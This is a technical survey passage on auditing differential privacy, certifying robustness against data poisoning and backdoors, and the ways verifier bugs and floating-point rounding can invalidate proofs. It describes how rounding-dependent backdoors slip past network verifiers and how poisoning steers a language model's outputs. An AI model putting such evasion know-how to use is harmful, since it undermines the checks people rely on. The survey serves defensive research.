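The ratio of an attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate matters much more for the lower bound on epsilon than its overall accuracy. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% is right 60% of the time but implies only that epsilon is at least 0.4. If those rates are 5% and 0.1%, the attack is right just 52% of the time, yet it implies an epsilon of at least 3.9 because a "member" answer is almost always correct.

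Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack outputs "member" for 400 of the first group and 20 of the second. The measured true-positive rate (TPR) of 40% and false-positive rate (FPR) of 2% give a lower bound on epsilon of ln 20, or 3.0, but these rates are only estimates. Exact binomial limits, each with a 2.5% chance of error, put the TPR at 36.9% or more and the FPR at 3.1% or less. Epsilon is therefore at least 2.5 at 95% confidence.

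With this number of runs, even a perfect attack would let the auditor show only that epsilon is at least 5.6. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the FPR would be 3.7/1,000. Raising the lower bound on epsilon to 8 would take about 11,000 runs of each kind.

Auditors of DP-SGD often get a higher figure from the same counts by assuming that the privacy loss follows the bell-curve formula from the previous section. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give the conversion:

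μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR)

With the limits from the example, μ is at least 1.87 − 0.33 = 1.54, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.3 at a delta of 0.00001. The direct method gave 2.5. The results differ so much because epsilon at that delta depends on outcomes too rare to show up in 2,000 runs, and this method infers their probabilities by assuming a bell curve. If the real distribution has another shape, the 7.3 may be wrong.

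### Running an audit

A full audit of a training procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a marked record, called a canary, that should be easy to detect, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
3. Give each model a score, such as its error on the canary.
4. Pick a threshold, count the two kinds of error and calculate the lower limit on epsilon.

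An audit's result depends heavily on the auditor's powers. A weak auditor can only add a record to the data and look at the finished model. A stronger one may see every noisy update during training, insert a chosen gradient directly, or choose the whole dataset. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every update, mainly because nobody knows how to prove a better guarantee in general against an attacker who doesn't.

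Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, reviewed 45 papers on audits. They wanted an audit that needs only one or two runs, leaves the training program unmodified and comes close to the true epsilon. Audits of simple procedures, such as adding noise to a single count, could do all three, but no audit of DP-SGD could. Audits that count an attack's errors over independent runs typically need about a thousand runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

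### Audits that need one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then guesses the result of each coin flip from the model. The auditor may skip the uncertain ones. If delta is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most

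e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for an epsilon of 1. The canaries all influence the same model, so the guesses are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses is nevertheless no more likely to be high than if they were, apart from a term that grows with delta. An ordinary binomial test therefore works. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the true rate is at least 77.8% at 95% confidence, and epsilon is at least ln(0.778/0.222), or about 1.25.

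On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved epsilon of 4, this method gave a lower limit of 1.8 on epsilon when the auditor saw every update. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Part of the gap comes from the analysis. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, point out that the 2023 method treats the auditor's most confident guesses like any others. The most confident of a huge number of guesses should almost certainly be right, so a correct answer there is weak evidence of a leak, while a wrong one is strong evidence against it. Xiang and colleagues nearly closed the gap for simple Gaussian noise by taking into account how the guesses rank by confidence. They also removed the term that grows with delta, which had made the 2023 method useless with more than 100 canaries in a test where delta was 0.01.

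*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) introduces an auditor that uses scores directly instead of converting them into yes-or-no guesses. For each canary, it adds up how far each noisy update points in that canary's direction. Over thousands of steps, these sums follow two bell curves, one for the canaries that were included and one for the rest, and the auditor calculates epsilon from the distance between the curves and their widths. The paper compares this auditor with the 2023 method and with a 2024 refinement by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, first on a correct program and then on three versions with planted faults. Each version claimed an epsilon of 8.

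| Program | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records sampled twice as often as accounted for | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes a fault only if its lower limit on epsilon is above the claimed 8. The 2023 method therefore missed all three faults, including one that almost tripled epsilon, and the 2024 method missed one. The new method caught all three, but it needs access to every update, and its limit is valid only if the scores follow bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues checked this assumption against simulations and found a good match except in the extreme tails, where they had few samples and where a fault that only rarely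 leaks a record would appear.

All these methods require some control over training. For a model that is already public, an outsider can compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, explain that this comparison can suggest a privacy leak where there is none. If the known members are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, a classifier can separate them by vocabulary alone, even if the audited model reveals nothing about which books it was trained on. The paper estimates how well the records' own features predict membership and corrects for it. This correction works only when the two groups overlap enough.

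### Thresholds chosen afterwards

Many published audits try a range of thresholds and report whichever gives the highest epsilon. This is like testing many models on one test set and quoting the best score without a correction. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated audits of a procedure whose true privacy loss they knew. At 95% confidence, a lower limit should exceed the true privacy loss in at most 5% of audits. When they used the threshold that gave the highest epsilon, it did so in up to 19.4%, and more data made the problem worse.

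They then repeated six published audits, five of which had chosen the threshold or the number of guesses in this way. Valid methods lowered those five audits' limits by 5% to 93%. In Milad Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audit of DP-SGD, for example, the limit fell from 6.8 to 5.4 for a proved epsilon of 8, and from 3.1 to 1.8 for a proved epsilon of 4. For proved epsilons of 4 and above, the uncorrected limits were 78% to 88% of the proved value, which made the proof look almost tight. The corrected limits were only 46% to 75% of the proved value.

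Some of the drop occurs because the corrections are too cautious. The corrected limits exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold using one part of the scores and calculate the limit from the rest.

### Faults in privacy software

Audits have been very good at finding programming errors. In 2022, for example, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training program with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and found that the true value was at least 2.79.

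In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries in February 2026 and reported 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces those steps to return the same outputs. Everything else in the program should behave identically, so any other difference is a leak. The tool also checks that the inputs to each noisy step have not changed by more than the declared sensitivity, which is the most that one record can alter a number before the program adds noise.

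Several of the faults were simple slips:

- SmartNoise, a toolkit for private statistics, limited extreme values in the data and then calculated a covariance from the original, unlimited data. One outlier could change the result by far more than the noise could hide.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression used only the lower end of a feature's range to calculate sensitivity. If the range started at zero, the program could conclude that it needed no noise.
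- Synthcity, which generates artificial records, set its noise to zero for certain combinations of settings.
- MOSTLY AI's data generator could run two private calculations on the same column but count the cost of only one, so the true epsilon was twice the reported one.
- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculated its batch size from the exact number of records, which is itself private if neighbouring datasets differ in size.

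An error in SmartNoise's SQL tool made its accounting too cautious, so not every fault weakened privacy. The researchers stopped each check at the first fault, so they probably undercounted the total. They found nothing wrong in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but that result covers only the datasets and program paths they tried.

Other faults arise when the program does not match the proof, such as when it shuffles the data but the reported epsilon assumes independent sampling. Annamalai and colleagues audited shuffled training in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) and found that the true epsilon could be up to four times the reported one.

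Computer arithmetic can also undermine a privacy guarantee whose proof is correct. The proof assumes noise that can take any value, but a computer can produce only certain numbers. Suppose a noise generator can return 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.1, and the true count is either 5 or 6. A published result of 6.1 is possible only if the count is 5, so it reveals the count. The real gaps between numbers are many orders of magnitude smaller, but Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that an attacker can exploit them in the standard way of generating Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian noise. In 2021 Benjamin Bichsel and colleagues built an automatic auditor, DP-Sniper, that detected this leak from outputs alone. It showed that a program with a claimed epsilon of 0.1 had a true epsilon above 0.25.

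### Defences with no proof

Some defences offer no guarantee and rely entirely on known attacks failing. InstaHide, which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, mixes each private image with several others and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. Its designers published 5,000 encoded images as a challenge. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues undid the sign flips by taking absolute values, trained a network to recognise which encodings shared a private image, and solved for the originals. They recovered recognisable versions of the private images in under an hour on one machine.

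Weaker evaluations can miss a failure because they average over records. If a defence protects 990 of 1,000 records perfectly and exposes the other ten completely, an attacker is right 50.5% of the time on average. That is barely better than guessing, even though ten people have no protection. The people exposed are often the unusual cases with the most to lose.

Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five such defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They adapted the attacks to each defence and measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. The original evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy did better than all five, even though it used so little noise that its proved epsilon was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

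### Do low measurements justify a large epsilon?

That last result is one of the best arguments for using DP-SGD even when epsilon is large. Clipping and a little noise evidently protect records in ways the proof doesn't capture. Supporters add that the proof assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. JetBrains relied on similar reasoning for its code-completion model, which has an epsilon of about 30. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva et al., 2023) calls an epsilon of up to 10 reasonable. Above 10, it describes the formal guarantee as weak or absent and says developers may need further evidence, such as audits.

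The objection is that an audit gives only a lower limit on epsilon, which a better attack can raise. In Dorseuil and colleagues' corrected figures, an auditor who saw only the finished model, a small image classifier, could show an epsilon of 1.1, against a proved 8. In another audit, also limited to the finished model, the auditor chose starting weights that made the canary stand out and reached 8.1, against a proved 10. The two audits used different models and data, but the second makes it hard to argue that hiding the intermediate updates is enough to make a large epsilon safe. Attackers seldom choose a model's starting weights, although anyone who publishes a model for others to fine-tune does choose them.

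The objectors have the stronger case for models whose weights become public. Anyone can keep a copy of a public model and attack it years later with methods that no auditor has tried, and the developer cannot then add more noise. A low audit result is still a good reason to prefer DP-SGD with a large epsilon to an unproved defence or no defence.

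## Poisoned training data and the links between the guarantees

Poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training records to control how the model behaves. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the data so that the model approves their loan. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also plants a trigger. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, mention a lane-detection system that misreads the road whenever a traffic cone is in view. Some attacks of this kind have required poisoning less than 1% of the training data.

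A poisoning certificate states how many records an attacker could change without altering the model's answer to a given input.

### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only that record's content. Adding or removing one record therefore leaves the others in place, so it changes only one part and at most one vote.

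Suppose 100 models vote on a road sign, with 61 votes for "stop", 30 for "speed limit" and 9 for other signs. Inserting or deleting one training record can switch at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 31 by two. After 15 such changes "stop" still wins by at least 46 to 45, but a sixteenth could reverse the result. Editing a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the edited version may land in a different part, so the guarantee covers only 7 edited records. The certificate has no chance of error as long as training is deterministic, which Levine and Feizi ensure by sorting the records and fixing the random seed.

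These are their results. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Training set | Models | Accuracy | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
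| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 reach about 95% accuracy, so splitting the data lowers accuracy substantially, although the older network design explains part of the difference. Using more models makes a larger lead possible, but each one learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both accuracy and robustness. Nine images are less than 0.02% of the training set.

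The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the unlabelled images and needs labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n and no more. The paper proves this in several cases but not in general. If the conjecture is true, voting among models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as few examples as possible.

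Voting also protects against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, but only if the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

The proof is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad record can take over a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses knowledge of the networks' internals to measure how they respond to changed labels. Real attacks may also do much less damage than the proof allows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to tune a small language model, to make it bring up a chosen subject. For one subject, the attack succeeded 36% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote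 of 20 models, although such a vote can certify robustness to at most 10 changes.

### Small changes to many records

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit both the number of altered records and the size of each alteration. They train each model on a random sample of the data with added noise. Each sample contains few of the poisoned records, and the noise hides small alterations in those it does contain.

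In one test, the models had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. The attacker could alter 2% of the training images, and the test image as well, each by an L2 distance of 1. Rose and Oprea's method still certified more than 45% of test images. An earlier method that adds noise but trains on every record certified none once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. However, Rose and Oprea had to train 10,000 models for the digits. The advantage of limiting the size of changes also shrinks quickly as the limit rises. On all ten digits, a limit of 2 gave almost the same certificates as no limit.

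### Bounding every possible training run

A single division gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but poisoning is harder to analyse. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding how much poisoning such a classifier can withstand is NP-complete.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore adapted interval bounds to training. Their program keeps a lowest and highest possible value for every parameter. At each step, it computes the range of gradients that any permitted change to the data could produce and widens the parameter intervals to match. The final intervals contain every model the attacker could have produced, and a verifier checks whether all these models give the same answer. The starting parameters, training settings and order of the data must stay fixed.

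For changed labels on handwritten digits, this took a few seconds, while a vote of 3,000 models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every test. The intervals become loose because errors build up over training as well as across layers. For a model with 10 parameters and 128 training points, computing the intervals took 2 seconds and gave a total width of 340. A mixed-integer solver that treated the whole training run as one problem reduced the width to 15, but took 54 minutes.

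*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extended the second approach with the first sound and complete verifier for gradient-based training. The solver finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other is worse. So far this works only for very small problems. With a single linear layer and 100 training points, the solver could finish within an hour for up to five changed labels, while interval methods certified nothing in the same experiments.

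### From privacy to robustness

Guarantees about robustness, privacy, poisoning and generalisation all show that a limited change in what goes in produces a limited change in what comes out, so a proof of one can often be turned into a proof of another.

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues did this in 2019 by treating the pixels of an image as differential privacy treats the records in a dataset. Suppose a program adds enough noise to an image that no change of L2 length up to r can raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Let p_A be the probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. After an attack, the first is at least e^−ε(p_A − δ) and the second at most e^ε·p_B + δ. The answer therefore cannot change if

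e^−ε × (p_A − δ) > e^ε × p_B + δ

With a noise level of σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise gives a radius of 0.28, while Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem gives 1.16. The first radius is smaller because a single pair of epsilon and delta describes the noise only crudely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) recovers the larger radius by using all the valid pairs together.

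### From privacy to poisoning

If changing one record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, then changing k records one after another can change that probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). An epsilon of 1 for one record therefore becomes 10 for ten records, which allows a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Delta also grows, here from 0.00001 to 0.13.

Suppose a developer trains many private models and takes a vote, and 1% of them misclassify a certain input. Poisoning could raise that share as follows:

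| Records changed | Epsilon for the group | Highest share of wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | no limit |

With the simpler calculation, the vote is guaranteed safe against only three changed records. A more careful calculation raises that limit to eight when the privacy loss follows a normal distribution. An epsilon of 1 then corresponds to a privacy parameter μ of about 0.27. Changing k records multiplies μ by k, and the wrong votes stay below half as long as k is at most eight.

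*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* makes this kind of calculation for DP-SGD. It also points out a mistake in an earlier analysis, which ignored that more poisoned records can move the sum of gradients further. The certificate still requires many training runs to estimate the vote.

Partition voting fits the same definition. If a system answers with one of 100 partition models chosen at random, an inserted record can change the probability of any answer by at most 0.01, so epsilon is 0 and delta is 0.01. Each additional inserted record adds at most 0.01 to delta, which is why the vote in the road-sign example survives 15 changes. But a delta of 0.01 is almost useless for privacy.

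### From privacy to generalisation

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that differential privacy also limits overfitting. Take one training record, swap it for a fresh one from the same population and train again. For the new model, the old record is an unseen example. Privacy limits how much the swap can change the probability of an error on that record, so on average over datasets

true error ≤ e^ε × training error + δ

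Here epsilon must cover replacing one record with another, not just adding or removing one. With a training error of 3%, the limit on the true error is 3.3% for an epsilon of 0.1, 8.2% for 1 and 22% for 2. For an epsilon of 8, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Dwork and colleagues also proved versions that hold with high probability for a single dataset. These results are why Thresholdout, the method for reusing a test set, adds noise to its answers.

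A poisoning certificate can also reduce the noise needed for privacy. If a system adds noise to each prediction instead of during training, the noise has to hide the largest effect that one record could have. Sosnin and colleagues show that a prediction needs less noise if it stays the same when many training records change. For an epsilon of 2, a yes-or-no prediction that stays the same whichever 15 records are replaced needs nearly 150 times less noise than the worst case.

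### One bottleneck, unequal guarantees

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) derives several guarantees from a single limit on how much information a model receives from its training data. The method tests random adjustments to a language model on the whole dataset and records only the result of each comparison, which can be a single bit. After 150 one-bit comparisons, the data have influenced the model through only 150 bits. This was enough to raise one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80.0% to 82.9%.

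With 7,473 training problems, the formula limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to 8.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The poisoning guarantee is vacuous, because its limit on the probability that one corrupted record changes the final model is 2.08, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The method would have to stop after seven comparisons to bring that limit below 10%.

### Where the guarantees conflict

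A certificate against backdoors has to cover changes to the training data and to the final input, and both use up the same lead in the vote. For Gaussian noise and a 99% vote between two classes, the condition is

(kμ)² + (r/σ)² < 2.33²

With μ = 0.27 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16 without poisoning, 0.95 with five poisoned records and 0.44 with eight. The models also have to reach that 99% despite noise in both training and the input.

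Robust training can also make a model less private. In 2019 Liwei Song and colleagues tested membership inference on CIFAR-10 networks, in a setup where random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right about 57% of the time for an ordinary network and 75% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network resisted adversarial perturbations on about 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images, so its robustness around an image was a strong clue that the image had been in the training set.

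Later work suggests that this conflict is avoidable. Jamie Hayes found in 2020 that either adversarial or ordinary training can overfit more, depending partly on the amount of data. Xiao Li and colleagues later found that stronger adversarial robustness did not necessarily make models more vulnerable to privacy attacks. A developer therefore has to audit a robust model to find out whether it leaks more or less about its training data than an ordinary one.

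Private training alone doesn't make a model robust to altered inputs either. Jiapeng Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models trained with standard DP-SGD get only weak robustness certificates. Their alternative, DP-CERT, trains on several noisy copies of each image and averages the copies' gradients before clipping, so they count as one record. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy by up to 2.5% over the best earlier method with the same privacy guarantee. Private training still lowers accuracy substantially, because the clipping and noise that protect the records also make it harder for the network to learn to classify noisy images.

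## How a correct proof can fail to protect a deployed system

A robustness proof usually assumes exact arithmetic and covers only a stated set of inputs. The deployed network runs on hardware that rounds numbers, the program that produced the proof may have bugs, and harmful inputs may lie outside the set. People may also think a valid certificate guarantees more than it does.

### Rounding

Many networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), this format cannot represent every whole number, so a computer that works from left to right gets

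16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

Subtracting first gives 1, and so does using 64-bit arithmetic, so the result depends on the precision and the order of the operations. That order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs in a batch.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a verified result. They searched for images whose distance from the decision boundary was almost exactly the largest allowed change, so a tiny numerical error could make the proof wrong.

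Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to build backdoors. They added a unit to a network for handwritten digits. The unit computes a sum like the one above, and a particular result makes the network give wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

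All ten tested configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that depends on precision. They also missed the hardest of three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, although that one never activated in the eight environments tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic rather than the deployed one.

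Those networks were sabotaged, and rounding does much less harm in ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a Lipschitz certifier whose designers had formally proved it correct for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, and found none in a search at the usual radii.

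Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys any finer detail. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at an L2 radius of 0.3. At least 24 of these certificates were false, because the network classified another image within the radius differently. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total. Rounding therefore poses little risk to a developer who trained a 32-bit network honestly, but someone who obtains a network from an untrusted source should not rely on an exact-arithmetic certificate.

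### A certificate that allows for rounding

Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. Murray's method keeps the constant for the network in exact arithmetic and adds separate bounds on the rounding error.

Suppose the deployed network's margin between the top class and a rival is m for a certain image. The exact network's margin for that image could be smaller by some amount E₁. Moving to another image within distance ε lowers the exact margin by at most Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. The deployed network's margin for the new image could be smaller again by E₂. The rival therefore cannot overtake the top class if

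m > Lε + E₁ + E₂

The program calculates E₁ and E₂ by following the worst possible rounding error through each layer, and checks that no number grows too large for the format. Before deployment, a developer can tighten both limits by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. These are the certified accuracies:

| Task | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
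|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The rounding limits grow with the overall size of the input, and the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times that of the change the certificate has to cover. For the 62-class task the ratio is only 35, and the loss is about one point even though the network has the same design.

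Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Rounding can also affect the certifier's own calculations. The earlier certifier avoided this by using exact fractions, but preparing the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray uses 64-bit numbers with a proved limit on their error, and the same step takes 20 seconds.

The method does not yet cover the hardware and formats that many large models use. Murray tested it only on fully connected networks, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing. Murray developed the proofs with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed them. But a separate certifier produced the results, and nobody has proved that program, about 2,000 lines of Python, correct.

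### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported a proof for every question about a set of vision transformers. No competitor found a counterexample for any of these questions. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with counterexamples they had planted themselves. For each chosen input, they picked a point near a corner of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a tiny margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that neither AutoAttack nor a second attack with 1,000 random restarts found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

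Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, "proved" false properties of networks that average overlapping blocks of values. Both relied on the same software library, whose code wrongly handled overlapping blocks as if they were separate. Because the verifiers shared this bug, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. Separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also shared errors. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Another verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, "proved" 29 of 30 false properties of three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown.

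The competition now includes such tests. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench was false, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. An entrant who knew this could avoid a penalty by never reporting a proof. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues had mixed in inputs without planted counterexamples. The networks built from 3-SAT problems also have known answers, half true and half false.

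Ladner and colleagues list these errors for the regular track in 2026:

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five entrants had none. The counts combine wrong answers with reports of violations without a valid counterexample, so they do not show how many proofs were false. Agate's total, for example, is partly due to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

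A low error count does not show that a verifier is sound either. SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around the most promising ones and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has computed stay within the limits. These results are unsound, according to its own description. It still reported 204 "proofs" and had only two errors of any kind.

Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same question. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the entrant keeps its points, but the counterexample does not refute anyone else's proof.

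### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can make its proofs checkable, as counterexamples already are, by writing out its reasoning for a separate, much simpler program to check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that for the verifier Marabou, this check relies on the Farkas lemma, which implies that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

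The network from the section on verification, y = 0.1 + relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), gives a small example. The claim is that y is positive for x between −1 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, write v for the output of the second ReLU, so that y = 0.1 + x − v. A counterexample would have to satisfy:

- y ≤ 0
- v − 0.5x ≤ 0
- −x ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines and half of the third gives y + v − x ≤ 0, which is impossible because y + v − x equals 0.1. The weights 1, 1 and 0.5 are the proof for this half of the range. On the other half, both ReLUs are off and y = 0.1, which directly contradicts y ≤ 0. The checker has to confirm that the sums are correct, that the two halves cover the whole range, and that the second line follows from the definition of a ReLU. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the weights.

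The checker must also be reliable. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, a language that lets users prove programs correct.

Producing proofs slows a verifier down, and the proofs take up a lot of memory. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write that the verifier also has to switch off any optimisation that its proof format does not support. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from proofs, which made them 37–82% smaller and 30–88% faster to check but added 7–20% to verification time.

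Only a few verifiers produce proofs, mostly in their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a standard format, so an independent checker can read the result. Ladner and colleagues would like the competition to eventually require such proofs. A checker that handled overlapping blocks correctly would have rejected the false proofs from the shared library, but it would have caught the rounding backdoors only if the proof also described how the deployed network rounds.

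### Hazards outside the specification

Pixel distance is a poor measure of physical change. If a camera shifts slightly, a sharp edge between black and white may move by one column of pixels, changing every value in that column by the full 255 levels. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an L2 change of √672, or about 26, when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The largest radius in the ImageNet results for randomized smoothing was 3 on the same scale.

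Researchers can certify robustness to some physical changes by writing a specification for each. Chong Xiang and colleagues did this for stickers in PatchCleanser, published in 2022. The method covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole sticker wherever it is. If the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks, no sticker of the stated size can change the result. On ImageNet, the method had 83.9% standard accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square sticker covering 2% of the image.

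In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to rotation. Their method samples many angles and bounds how much the image can change between neighbouring ones. It reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Weather is harder to specify because no simple formula describes every way that fog or snow can alter a photograph. One approach is to train a generative network to produce the changes and then verify it together with the classifier. A competition benchmark does this with a generator that slants handwritten digits. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from a stated range of settings, but only testing can show whether those images resemble what a real camera would record. Developers cannot specify an object that nobody anticipated.

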